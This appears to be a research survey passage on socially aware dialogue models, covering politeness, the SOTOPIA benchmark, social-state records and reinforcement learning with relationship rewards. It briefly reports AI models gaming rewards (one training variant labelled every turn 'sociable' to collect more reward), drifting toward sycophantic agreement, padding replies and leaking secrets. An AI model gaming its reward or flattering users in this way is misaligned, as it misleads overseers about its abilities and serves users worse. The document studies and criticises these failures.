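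The right manner also depends on the listener's culture, so a model that is too cautious with an American user can still be too direct with an Iranian one. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of taarof, a Persian form of ritual politeness in which people may, for example, decline an offer several times before accepting it. Where the situation called for taarof, leading models scored more than 40% below native speakers and defaulted to Western directness.

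The evidence from English and German speakers favours corrections that say plainly that a statement is wrong and are kind about everything else. Nobody has properly tested that combination against the alternatives. *Pushback in a Haystack* considered a fifth group of replies combining explicit refutation with affirmation, but left it out because the models had written too few such replies.

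## Putting a social state into generation

To soften a correction well, a dialogue system needs some idea of what the listener knows and how they feel. Abulimiti and colleagues proposed in 2023 that future systems represent this social state explicitly. Several research groups have since built systems that give a language model such a representation before it replies, though none was built specifically for hedging.

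In older dialogue systems, one component kept a record of the conversation's state, another chose an action from that state, and a third put the action into words. The voice assistants Cortana, Google Assistant and Bixby, all of which Larry Heck worked on, used this chain. In *The Conversation Inside the Model*, a 2026 keynote at the dialogue conference SIGDIAL, Heck argues that chat models broke it. Researchers still track dialogue states, now often by prompting a language model, but in chat systems "state no longer drives generation".

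Heck's example comes from a task in which one person guides another along a route, using maps that don't quite match. The guide says to walk north until the Roman baths. A human follower objects at once that their map has no Roman baths. A speech model, given the same instruction and context, answers "Uh-huh." The reply is fluent and polite, but it leaves the guide wrongly thinking that both maps show the baths.

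Giving the model a record isn't enough to restore the chain. The record has to be accurate, the reply has to depend on it, and any improvement has to be larger than the model would get from reasoning for longer. If the purpose is to save face, researchers also have to measure face.

### Role-play with private goals

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is the benchmark that several of these systems use. It has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, each with a personality, an occupation and a secret. Two players, usually language models, take a character each. Both know the setting, for instance that someone is selling an antique chair on a patio for $100, but each knows only their own goal. In this case, the buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants to get $90. They take turns speaking, gesturing or acting, for up to 20 turns.

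A judge then reads the whole conversation and gives each character seven scores. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and compared its scores with people's on 200 conversations. The last column shows the correlation when models played the characters:

| Score | Range | What it measures | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved the private goal | 0.71 |
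| Material benefit | −5 to 5 | Money and other practical gains | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the conversation helped or harmed the relationship | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour was natural and in character | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the character learned something new and important | 0.33 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws | 0.33 |
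| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the character gave away a secret | 0.22 |

Because the goal and relationship scores are separate, a character who gets the chair for $80 by insulting the seller should score well on the goal and badly on the relationship. The relationship score is the closest measure of face, though it also covers the character's own status and reputation. But it is one number for a whole conversation, so a single humiliating remark could easily have little effect on it. The judge's scores are also based only on what the characters do, so they can miss embarrassment that a partner hides.

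The goal and relationship scores did diverge when people took part. On 20 of the hardest tasks, people averaged about 6 for goals and GPT-4 averaged 4.85, but their relationship scores were much the same. GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, and usually repeated the other speaker's point before answering it. It also gave way sooner. When two characters disagreed about what music to play, it tended to offer a compromise, while people tended to stick to their goals.

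Newer models score so close to the maximum for goals that the score barely distinguishes them. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted SOTOPIA's situations to check the agreed plan against both characters' private circumstances. Of the 13 models they tested, 12 averaged above 9 out of 10 for goals. Yet 36% of the conversations that scored at least 8 failed the check, because the plan didn't work, the two characters recorded different plans, or the conversation didn't support what they recorded. In one example, Maya asks Leo for a hand with tomorrow's client pitch. The reply "Don't worry, I'll take over" sounds kind, but Maya only wants someone to look over the slides. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 9.61 for goals and passed the check 52% of the time, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 9.54 and passed 82.5% of the time.

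*SocialGym* found that a judge's overall SOTOPIA scores agreed with the results of competitive games in 92.5% of pairs of players, but the judge could read the results in the transcript. In *SocialArena* (2026), every model tested as a judge was substantially worse than human annotators at matching experts' preferences between replies. Gains on SOTOPIA are therefore some evidence of better social behaviour, but small gains need more support than a judge's score.

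### From a story to a structured record

Stories and transcripts leave out most of what people notice and think. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make this information explicit. One language model, the parser, reads a story without seeing the question that will be asked about it. For each moment, it fills in a form with the state of the environment and what each character observes and does. The observations can include private beliefs, goals and feelings, marked as mental states.

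Suppose Sally puts an apple in a basket and leaves, and Tom then moves the apple to a box. For the move, the form shows an action for Tom and no observation for Sally. A second model receives the story and the completed form, then reasons in writing about where Sally will look before answering. In the comparison condition, the same model reasons from the story alone.

Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as the parser and seven models, including o3, to answer the questions. These are the average scores:

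| Test | What the questions are about | Reasoning alone | With the record | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Where a character thinks an object is | 87.3% | 92.5% | 1.3 to 9.1 |
| ParaToMi | The same, in more varied wording | 83.7% | 90.4% | 3.4 to 9.8 |
| HiToM | What one character thinks another believes | 74.9% | 77.4% | −0.8 to 5.4 |
| FANToM | Who knows what when people join and leave a conversation | 38.5% | 49.6% | 7.4 to 14.8 |
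| MMToM-QA | The beliefs and goals of someone looking for an object | 57.0% | 59.8% | 0.1 to 5.9 |

The headline result is that o1, an older OpenAI model, improved by about half on FANToM, from 41.5% to 62.3%. A model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly. The published FANToM scores are all consistent with a total of 53 conversations, so o1 probably gained 11. That is still a large effect, and the average gain over seven models is more convincing than any single model's gain.

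Both conditions let the model reason in writing, but the record needed an extra call to a strong model. When o3 answered from its own records, it improved on three tests and got slightly worse on the other two, ToMi and HiToM, where it already scored above 90%. So some of the average gain could come from o3 helping weaker models. But that can't explain all of it, because records from o3-mini, which did worse than o1 when answering by itself, raised o1's score on ParaToMi from 83.5% to 94.3%. On the same test, GPT-4o did better with the record than with methods that made more calls, including a debate between several copies of a model. These results are good evidence that the content of the record helped, at least on ParaToMi.

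On several tests, Zhou and colleagues gave the parser rules, for example that characters perceive everything in their own room and nothing outside it, and for ToMi they added a worked example. Their printed prompt for answering the questions has no separate place for these rules, so the comparison model may have had to guess them. The record could have helped partly because it conveyed them.

The records contained many mistakes. Zhou and colleagues corrected records for 100 ParaToMi stories by hand and had GPT-5 score each parser's version against them. Formatting counted for 30% of the score and correct observations for 70%. The best parser in this comparison, o3-mini, scored 0.707, which means it scored only about 0.58 for the observations if its formatting was perfect. The answers seem to depend on the records, even when the records are wrong. Better parsers tended to help more, though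 not in strict order, and in a sample of 64 wrong answers that o1 gave from its own records, 80% started with a mistake in the record.

All five tests are about knowledge and belief, not whether a remark would embarrass anyone. A sixth test, in the paper's appendix, is closer to real replies because models must summarise a meeting without revealing private information to outsiders. The record raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 74.0%, but the average over seven models rose only from 83.9% to 86.1%, and three got worse.

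### One tutoring turn as a record

The record below is an invented illustration, in Zhou and colleagues' format, of the pupil from the earlier example who has tried twice to solve $2x + 6 = 14$. The pupil has divided $2x$ and 14 by two but forgotten to divide the 6.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Environment | The worksheet shows $x + 6 = 7$, crossed out twice. The pupil has stopped writing. |
| Pupil's observations | The tutor saw both attempts. Mental state: thinks the step should be easy, is embarrassed, expects to fail again. |
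| Tutor's observations | The pupil made the same mistake both times. Mental state: knows the next step. |
| Pupil's action | Says "I don't know." |
| Tutor's action | None yet |

Zhou and colleagues also use these records to choose what to say. In their terms, a social world model makes two predictions:

$$p(A_t^{-i} \mid S_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(S_{t+1} \mid S_t,\, A_t^{-i},\, a_t^i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the social state at moment $t$, $a_t^i$ is what speaker $i$ does, and $A_t^{-i}$ is what everyone else does. The model predicts the other people's actions from the current state, and then the next state from the current state and everyone's actions. Zhou and colleagues have a language model write out one likely next state in words, rather than training a special network to calculate these probabilities.

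In the Foresee and Act method, the agent drafts an action, a language model predicts the state that would follow, and the agent uses the prediction to revise its draft. In the illustration, the tutoring system drafts "What's the next step?" The model predicts that the pupil would face another question they can't answer and feel tested. The system then revises the draft to "I think you could get rid of the six first. What would that leave on the left?"

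A record like this might well have prevented the repeated question in the 2023 example of goal mismatch. But the most important entries are guesses. The reply "I don't know" could come from an embarrassed pupil or a bored one, and a wrong entry would look as convincing as a right one. The format also has no field for how close the two speakers are or what either would find humiliating, so that information is recorded only if the parser includes it in the free text.

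Zhou and colleagues tried Foresee and Act on the hardest SOTOPIA tasks, in 100 conversations with GPT-4o as the partner. Goal scores rose by up to 18% in most pairings of an agent with a predicting model, and stayed level or fell in the others. The agents without predictions had no chance to revise a draft, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the predicted state from the benefit of a second attempt. An agent prompted to think again and revise its draft would have been a better control.

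The results also cover only the goal score. When revising, the agent is told to use the predicted mental states to better achieve its own goal, and the gain was larger in competitive scenarios than in cooperative ones. Knowing that someone is embarrassed can help a speaker spare them or, as Goffman's street sellers knew, win. Without the relationship scores, we can't tell which way the agents used this knowledge.

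### Writing the state before the reply

Zhang and Jaitly (2025), in *SAGE*, trained a model to write its own record of the social state with each reply. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, first labelled every utterance in 181,388 Reddit conversations with a motivation, an emotion and topics. The researchers then moved each user turn's labels to the start of the following reply. The training target for a reply thus contained an assessment of the user, a plan for the assistant's own motivation and emotion, and the words of the reply, in that order. Fine-tuning applied the ordinary next-token loss to all three parts.

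As another illustration, such a model might respond to the stuck pupil by first writing that the user is embarrassed and wants help, and that the assistant will be supportive and make a suggestion. It would then write, "I think you could get rid of the six first." Because the assessment and plan come first, every word of the reply can depend on them. A designer can also read them and change them, as with Rea's settings.

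The fairest test of the labels compares this model with one that the researchers trained on the same conversations without them. Language models judged 2,544 pairs of conversations:

| Judge | Preferred the model without labels | No consistent preference | Preferred the model with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32.4% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Mixtral | 26.9% | 41.0% | 32.1% |

Zhang and Jaitly mark both differences as highly significant. For GPT-3.5 this seems to be a mistake, because the model with labels won 869 comparisons and lost 823, which gives a p-value of about 0.27 on a simple sign test. The difference is clear when Mixtral is the judge, but Mixtral also generated the labels and was the starting point for both models, and Zhang and Jaitly rely mainly on GPT-3.5 because of this possible bias. The labelled model also generated extra text before each reply. A third model that generated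 general reasoning of the same length would have shown whether emotion and motivation labels help more than general reasoning does.

In the paper's more impressive result, GPT-3.5 preferred the final system to the original Mixtral by 43% to 21%. By then the researchers had added two rounds of training on the best of 16 candidate replies per turn, followed by preference training. They didn't put the unlabelled model through these stages, so the result provides very little evidence about the effect of the labels. The replies had also shrunk to about a quarter of their original length, and the judge's instructions described a good chatbot as colloquial, humorous, sympathetic and "not overly verbose".

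Zhang and Jaitly show more directly that replies can depend on the plan, by increasing the probability of chosen words in it. In one example, a user says that her husband's co-worker asked her out, and that she found it rude and refused. With "reassurance" as the motivation, the reply is that she made the right decision. With "disagreement", the reply is that he was just being friendly and deserves another chance. The plan can clearly make a reply save or threaten the user's face here. Changing the plan doesn't always change the reply, since "optimism" and "playful" produced exactly the same answer to a question about the future of AI. These are also selected examples, and they change the plan rather than the assessment of the user. Zhang and Jaitly don't report how often that assessment was right.

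When the model generated its own plan, the motivation was most often "agreement" and the emotion "supportive". This may be because Zhang and Jaitly kept only training conversations in which every utterance scored as clearly positive, which probably removed most of the quarrels, refusals and corrections. A plan to agree would make a chatbot's sycophancy easier to see and change, but wouldn't prevent it. Such a plan would also suit a tutor badly. In one conversation about a maths problem, the model gave a friendly reply but no solution. Its score on a standard set of school maths problems also fell from 26.7% to 23.4%.

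SAGE writes a new assessment for every reply. *Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives simulated characters an emotional state that carries over between conversations. It consists of three numbers, for pleasure, energy and feeling in control, which fade by half every two hours after an event such as an insult. A program turns the numbers into a short description of the mood and adds it to the prompt. Language-model judges scored the characters' emotional continuity about twice as high with this state as without it, but continuity is close to what the prompt had asked for. Empathy rose by 28% for GPT-5.2 but fell by about 6% for Grok, and Fu and colleagues suggest that Grok may have given too much weight to its own mood and too little to its partner's. A record of the speaker's own feelings could be the wrong one to keep when the goal is to spare somebody else's face.

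### Keeping several guesses open

"I don't know" can mean several things, so a record with a single interpretation may commit the system too early. Xia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, keep a list of three to five possible intentions with a probability for each. After every utterance $o_{t+1}$ from the partner, they update the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

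$$B_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid \theta)\, B_t(\theta)$$

$B_t(\theta)$ is the current probability of intention $\theta$, and $P(o_{t+1} \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a partner with that intention would say $o_{t+1}$. GPT-4o lists the intentions and estimates the likelihoods.

Suppose the tutoring system gives a 30% chance that the pupil wants help without being embarrassed, 50% that they want time to think, and 20% that they just want to finish. The pupil then says "I don't know, can we skip it?" If the likelihoods of this remark under these three goals are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the new probabilities are 62%, 17% and 21%.

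The system also calculates how sure it is:

$$C_t = 1 - \frac{H(B_t)}{\log k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of intentions and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all of them are equally likely. $C_t$ is 0 for complete uncertainty and 1 for certainty. In the example it rises only from 0.06 to 0.16. When confidence is low, the agent should ask a question that will reveal the partner's intention. This is sensible in a negotiation, but with a pupil who has just failed to answer twice, another question could be the most threatening move available, unless it is an easy one such as "Do you want a hint?" A rule based only on uncertainty doesn't account for the harm a question might do.

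Xia and colleagues tested the method on SOTOPIA, with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the speaker and GPT-4o as its partner:

| What the speaker had | Goal, all tasks | Mean of seven scores, all tasks | Goal, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 6.71 | 3.13 | 5.90 |
| Tracked intentions | 7.32 | 3.45 | 5.93 |
| The partner's true goal | 7.62 | 3.38 | 6.14 |

Tracking helped over the full set of tasks but made almost no difference to goal achievement on the hard ones. Xia and colleagues emphasise that it slightly beat knowing the partner's true goal on the mean of all seven scores, though they don't separate the relationship score from the rest. They think uncertainty led the speaker to explore more. Another explanation is that tracking gave a small model a running commentary from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, while the true-goal condition did not. A commentary by GPT-4o on some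 other subject would have been a useful control. Knowing the true goal still helped more with achieving goals, so accuracy seems to have mattered there.

### Letting beliefs limit what the system may say

The best-controlled experiment of this kind doesn't ask the speaking model to interpret a list of beliefs at all. In the system of Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, a small classifier estimates whether each fact on a given list is true and whether the partner knows it. A program uses the estimates to choose a fact, and the language model only puts it into words. To build common ground, the program picks a fact $E$ that is very probably true and that the partner very probably knows already:

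$$P(E) \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad P(K_B E) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

$K_B E$ means that partner $B$ knows $E$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for error. Li and colleagues call an act adversarial only if the partner very probably does not know $E$.

In one game, two players with different lists of friends have to find the friend they share. GPT-4 succeeded in 75.0% of games by itself, 77.9% with written reasoning, 76.5% when it reviewed its own answers, and 82.5% with BEDA. When random beliefs replaced the estimated ones, BEDA's success rate fell to 75.1%, so the gain depended on having the right beliefs, not just on the extra structure. An earlier method that put all the estimated beliefs into the prompt, without limiting what the model could say, reached 76.0%. BEDA's conversations were also slightly shorter than those with written reasoning. However, a small Qwen model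 did slightly worse with BEDA than alone.

The classifier was about 90% accurate in this game and in one about deceiving a burglar, but 74% accurate in a negotiation over camping supplies. In all three, researchers had supplied the list of facts and could check what each player knew or wanted, but nobody can draw up such a list for a pupil's embarrassment.

The definitions are a long way from capturing face. "Subtract six from both sides" is true and the pupil doesn't know it, so it meets the conditions for an adversarial act, as does almost everything a good tutor says. The hedged version states the same fact, so it would count as one too, and Li and colleagues leave a separate category for hedging to future work. Their method could still be useful to a tutor if the program chose a manner as well as a fact, for instance by ruling out bare instructions when the pupil is probably embarrassed.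 That would build in the link from the pupil's state to the wording, but the program would still have to estimate the embarrassment, which is harder.

### Inferring a state and using it

Rules like these may be necessary because models often fail to use a state they have. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini explicit descriptions of people's beliefs, but the model didn't consistently use them to choose suitable actions. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) instructed 16 models that handle images and text to reason about other people's beliefs at a particular depth, and found that the models' behaviour didn't reliably change to match.

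*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify a speaker's mental states and use them to predict what follows, using real conversations from counselling, emotional support and requests for charity donations. Most of the 14 models identified beliefs, wishes or feelings at least 80% of the time, though they had particular trouble with trust. The models then received only a list of these mental states and had to pick which of four conversations would follow. Most scored around the 25% expected by chance, or lower. Gemini 3 Pro reached about 83%, and giving weaker models its written reasoning raised their scores by up to 76 points.

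This test was deliberately artificial, and scores rose as Yadav and colleagues restored the earlier conversation. A system with both the transcript and the record would have an easier task. Gemini's result also suggests that the gap is not permanent. But for most of the models tested, adding "the pupil is embarrassed" to the prompt would not guarantee a gentler reply.

Heck's group tries to find the social state inside the model. Their system, Latent-IM, works with conversational moves such as acknowledging, checking and asking. A small controller uses a speech model's internal activity to predict the human follower's next move. It scored 0.60, while large language models given the transcript scored about 0.4, no better than always guessing the most common move. To produce a chosen move, the system adds a fixed pattern to the model's activity. When the researchers supplied the right move,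 the model carried it out 60% of the time, compared with 34% for a direct prompt and 50% for the best alternative method. When the controller chose the move, the replies matched the human move 47% of the time, compared with 34% for the unmodified model.

Ordinary fine-tuning matched the human moves as often as Latent-IM did, so Latent-IM's main advantage is that it trains far fewer parameters and leaves the model unchanged. It also shows that changing an internal state can change the reply, which a better score from a longer prompt wouldn't show. Heck's moves don't include softening, though, and a model could check an instruction rudely or politely. If researchers found a similar pattern for hedging, they could probably make a model hedge on demand, but the controller would still need to learn when a pupil needs it.

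## Rewarding social outcomes over a whole conversation

Models that can describe a listener's feelings often fail to act on them. Another way to fix this is to change what training rewards. The model takes part in whole conversations, a judge scores how they turned out, and training makes the utterances that led to good outcomes more likely. Abulimiti and colleagues suggested something similar in 2023, using reinforcement learning to work out where hedges should go.

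### One score for many utterances

Suppose a tutor speaks ten times in a session, and at the end the pupil solves the equation and wants to try another. The session deserves a high score, but one of the ten utterances may have been a curt remark that the pupil got over, and another the hint that rescued the session. If training gives all ten the same reward, it encourages the curt remark as much as the hint. The error should eventually average out, because curt remarks will turn up more often in sessions that go badly, but that could take a very large number of sessions.

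Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, tried to divide the credit more sensibly, using SOTOPIA's role-plays with private goals. They had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and rate how much every utterance had contributed to the result. The reward for utterance $a_t$ is

$$r_t = G \cdot A(a_t, \tau)$$

where $G$ is the score for the whole conversation $\tau$, and $A$ is the utterance's contribution, from 0 to 1. If a buyer's goal score is 9, the offer that closed the deal might earn the full 9, a remark that helped a little might earn 3, and the goodbye would earn nothing.

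GPT-4o had access to the partner's reactions when it produced its ratings, but those reactions are not available when a model is about to speak. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict the ratings from the conversation up to that point. The speaking model, Qwen2.5-7B, first learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. It was then trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which it generated 16 possible replies at a time and training favoured those that the reward model scored above the group's average.

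On SOTOPIA's hard tasks, with the imitation model as partner, the way of dividing the credit made a large difference:

| Reward for each utterance | Goal score (0–10) |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 |
| The same for every utterance | 5.61 |
| Everything to the most important utterance | 6.64 |
| Shares that add up to the final score | 6.74 |
| A separate rating for each utterance | 7.21 |

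Only the last method beat imitation, and giving every utterance equal credit made the model much worse. Letting GPT-4o see what came after each utterance it rated also helped, raising the final version's score from 6.69 to 7.81.

The formula has a drawback for saving face. Because $A$ is never negative, an insult in a conversation that ends well gets at least as much reward as a remark that had no effect.

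### Rewarding the relationship as well as the goal

Yu and colleagues calculated these rewards for several of SOTOPIA's scores and trained models on each one. Their full system uses the average of the rewards for goal, relationship and knowledge:

| Reward | Goal (0–10) | Relationship (−5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 2.49 |
| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 |
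| Knowledge | 6.93 | 2.56 |
| All three | 7.81 | 3.41 |

A model rewarded only for its relationship with its partner achieved its goals as well as one rewarded only for achieving them. Getting on with the partner seems to help a speaker get what they want, at least in these role-plays and with this judge.

With GPT-4o as the partner, the full system scored 7.17 on the hard tasks and 8.31 on the full set, compared with 6.97 and 8.19 for GPT-4o itself. Yu and colleagues call this state of the art, but two systems in their comparison did slightly better on the full set (8.41 and 8.42). Another method, AMPO, scored 7.50 on the hard tasks by reasoning at length before each utterance.

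The benefit of combining rewards also looks fragile. Yu and colleagues write that the choice of weights has little effect, but when they doubled the weight on any one of the three rewards, the goal score on the hard tasks fell to between 7.05 and 7.41, about the same as with the goal reward alone. Doubling the weight on the goal reward gave the lowest goal score of the three, which is hard to explain except as chance variation between training runs. If so, chance may also account for some of the 7.81.

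The combined reward also had the side effect of lowering the score for keeping secrets, which runs from −10 to 0, from −0.09 to −0.61 on the full set. None of the three rewards penalised giving away a secret, and confiding in people is one way to get closer to them.

### Planning over several turns

*SOTOPIA-RL* still improves one reply at a time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, train on complete conversations, and treat pursuing a goal and looking after the relationship as aims that can compete. Their reward for each turn is

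$$R_t = 0.3\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_{t,i}\, r_{t,i}$$

with the score for the outcome added at the last turn. The six qualities $r_{t,i}$ are progress towards the goal, choice of tactics, care for the partner's feelings, staying in character, coherence, and being a well-made turn. For each quality, a judging model writes two to four pass-or-fail tests that suit the moment, and $r_{t,i}$ is the share that the utterance passes. The instructions for judging care for the partner mention dignity and "face preservation". With the stuck pupil, a suitable test might be whether the tutor avoids asking again for the step the pupil couldn't give.

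The weights $w_{t,i}$ change with the stage of the conversation. They are higher for coherence, character and rapport at the beginning, higher for the goal in the middle, and balanced between the two at the end. Rea, the estate agent that made small talk before asking about money, followed much the same principle.

To assign credit, a second network estimates the total reward still to come, $V(s_t)$, from the state of the conversation $s_t$. The basic measure of an utterance is how much better things went than this network expected:

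$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is 0.95, so later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose the network's estimate of the reward from the rest of a tutoring session is 0.5, and two possible replies would each earn 0.2 immediately. The estimate rises to 0.7 if the first reply gets the pupil writing again, and drops to 0.2 if the pupil goes quiet after the second. The values of $\delta_t$ are then about 0.37 and −0.11, so training encourages the first reply and discourages the second, even though their immediate rewards are equal. The full method also passes part of each later $\delta_t$ back to earlier turns.

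Wang and colleagues trained four small models and tested each with four different partners. These are the averages on 259 new scenarios, with relationship change on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Model | Goals achieved: before | After | Relationship change: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3% | 52.3% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.8% | 54.7% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 59.6% | 0.24 | 0.34 |
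| Gemma 3 4B | 30.5% | 52.3% | −0.09 | 0.13 |

Both scores rose for every model. GPT-5.5, which had none of this training, was still well ahead on goals, at 69.0%.

Further tests with Qwen2.5-7B as the speaker and GPT-5.5 as the partner show where the improvement came from:

| Training | Goals achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Outcome reward only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
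| Full reward | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| Full reward without progress towards the goal | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Full reward without care for the partner | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| Full reward without coherence | 62.6% | 0.472 |

The model learned almost nothing from the outcome reward alone, as we would expect from the credit problem. Without the reward for care, training lowered the relationship score. A model that learns to pursue goals can therefore become harder on its partner if nothing in the reward prevents it.

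The last row is relevant to the 2023 idea that coherence competes with tact. If the two competed, removing the reward for coherence should have raised the relationship score, but the score fell. This is only indirect evidence against the idea, because the model had already learned to be coherent and the score doesn't measure hedging.

On SOTOPIA's hard tasks with GPT-5.5 as partner, training raised relationship scores for both Qwen3-8B and Gemma but lowered their goal scores, Qwen3-8B's from 6.58 to 5.94 and Gemma's from 7.05 to 6.22. Wang and colleagues list excessive compromise among the system's remaining faults.

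They also retrained Sotopia-RL on their own data. It averaged 5.09 on the hard tasks and 6.53 on the full set, far below the published 7.17 and 8.31. The partners and the judge also differed, so scores from different papers are not comparable even when the benchmark has the same name. In the 259 new scenarios, the retrained system achieved more goals than the untrained model but had a lower relationship score (0.26 against 0.31), whereas Yu and colleagues found that both improved.

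### Utterances that don't advance the goal

A greeting or an apology may be the right thing to say without bringing the speaker closer to the goal. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, a separate group, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), designed a reward for this situation. Their model first writes a strategy, including an aim for the next utterance such as "rebuild trust", and then writes the utterance.

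Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores progress towards the overall goal from 0 to 10 before and after the utterance. The reward depends on the change relative to the distance left to 10. No change earns 0.5, and going from 4 to 7 earns 0.75 because it covers half the remaining distance. When the model generates eight possible replies and their goal scores barely differ, the differences may just be noise from the judge, so the program ignores them and rewards the replies for carrying out the strategy instead.

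Wang and colleagues tested the judge on eight copies of a dialogue that differed only in trivial ways, such as an extra space. For some dialogues, the variance of the judge's scores reached 0.6. The program switches to the strategy reward when the variance is 0.3 or less, so this noise alone could sometimes keep the goal reward in use.

With GPT-4o as the partner, this system scored 7.65 on the hard tasks and 8.78 on the full set, compared with 7.23 and 8.56 for the same two-step model trained only on goal completion. In a separate test, removing the goal reward for utterances lowered the goal score from 7.63 to 7.21 and left the relationship score almost unchanged (3.40 and 3.39).

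In a variant that failed, the model predicted whether each turn was for making progress or for being sociable, and the prediction determined which reward applied. After about 50 training steps, the model classed every turn as sociable. Its final score on the hard tasks was 7.05, slightly lower than before this training. Wang and colleagues suspect a problem with the scale of the rewards. As they describe it, the reward for progress ranges from 0 to 1 and the reward for following the strategy ranges from 1 to 5, so a model could have received more reward by giving up on progress altogether.

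### Training the strategy apart from the wording

A reply can fail because it uses the wrong strategy or because it carries out the right one badly. For emotional support, *DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to read the conversation and pick one of eight strategies, such as asking a question, reflecting feelings or making a suggestion. It separately trains another model to write the reply, given the conversation and the chosen strategy.

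Both models learn first from human supporters, then from pairs of better and worse examples through direct preference optimisation. If a single model chose the strategy and worded the reply, a reply with a good strategy but cold wording would count as a bad example, and training would discourage the strategy as well as the wording.

To find the worse examples, Zhang and colleagues generated replies with ordinary fine-tuned models and had a language model look for errors, guided by cases that three psychologists had labelled. They distinguish five types:

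| Error | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Strategy mismatch | The strategy doesn't suit the person's state or the moment |
| Lack of empathy | The reply doesn't recognise the person's feelings |
| Early emotion shift | The reply moves on before acknowledging the feelings |
| Template response | The reply uses stock phrases that could go to anyone |
| Emotion misread | The reply mistakes what the person feels |

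They used strategy mismatches to train the choice of strategy, and the next three types to train the wording. In an example of early emotion shift, someone who has lost their job asks how the supporter got through the same thing, and the supporter tells them to "put your mind to it and make a plan". Counting soft words would not catch several of these errors. One template response reads "I understand that, I'm sorry to hear that", which is polite but not specific to this person's break-up.

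Separate training reduced the Llama version's overuse of certain strategies. A measure of this bias, where 0 means no strategy is favoured, fell from 0.28 to 0.15. The model still had difficulty choosing the same strategy as the human supporter at a given moment, and its F1 rose only from 24.0 to 27.1 out of 100. Earlier systems had the same difficulty placing hedges.

Three licensed psychology experts compared 100 pairs of replies and preferred the separately trained system for fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness, although an AI judge had scored it slightly lower for helpfulness and professionalism. By the researchers' own classification, only 27% of its replies were free of errors, about 7 percentage points more than with ordinary fine-tuning.

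*DecoupledESC* compares single replies rather than rewarding the result of a conversation. This avoids the credit problem, but the method can't detect when a reply that looked wrong at the time helped in the end.

### Would people give the same scores?

A reward for good relationships could teach a model to put being pleasant above everything else, much as preference training sometimes led to social sycophancy. *SocialRL*'s relationship judge counts agreement as one kind of evidence, so a model could raise its score by agreeing more. The goal score provides some protection, because its judge must find a quotation in which the partner clearly commits to something, and a vague "That sounds nice" counts as failure.

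GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so Yu and colleagues checked whether their model had merely learned to produce what GPT-4o scores highly. They replaced the judge with four other models, and all four gave the full system higher goal scores than imitation or the goal reward alone. The higher scores are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of GPT-4o, but language models may share a bias toward the same kind of talk.

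Human raters were less impressed. They scored 28 conversations per method without knowing which method was which:

| System | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π (an earlier method) | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human raters put the systems in the same order as GPT-4o did, and Yu and colleagues present this as confirmation. But adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised the scores GPT-4o gave by 0.60 points and the scores people gave by only 0.09, a gain too small to mean much with 28 conversations. The human raters scored only goals, so they did not test the claim that relationships improved.

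Length may explain part of the gap. The full system averaged 76.5 words per utterance, compared with 37.2 for the imitation model, and its conversations averaged 19.6 turns. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign that the model had not collapsed into short, repetitive replies. But people playing the original SOTOPIA tasks used about 17 words per turn, and few of them would enjoy such long replies from a friend.

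*SocialRL* has stronger evidence that its judges agree with people. Three annotators scored 100 conversations, and their average ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationship change. The correlation was 0.82 for scores on individual turns. Wang and colleagues did not report human ratings comparing conversations from before and after training, which would show whether people notice the improvement.

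### Simulated partners and real face

In both role-play studies, annotators read conversations between two language models, so no participant could be embarrassed. A simulated partner may also respond without complaint to things a person would not forgive, or agree where a person would keep refusing.

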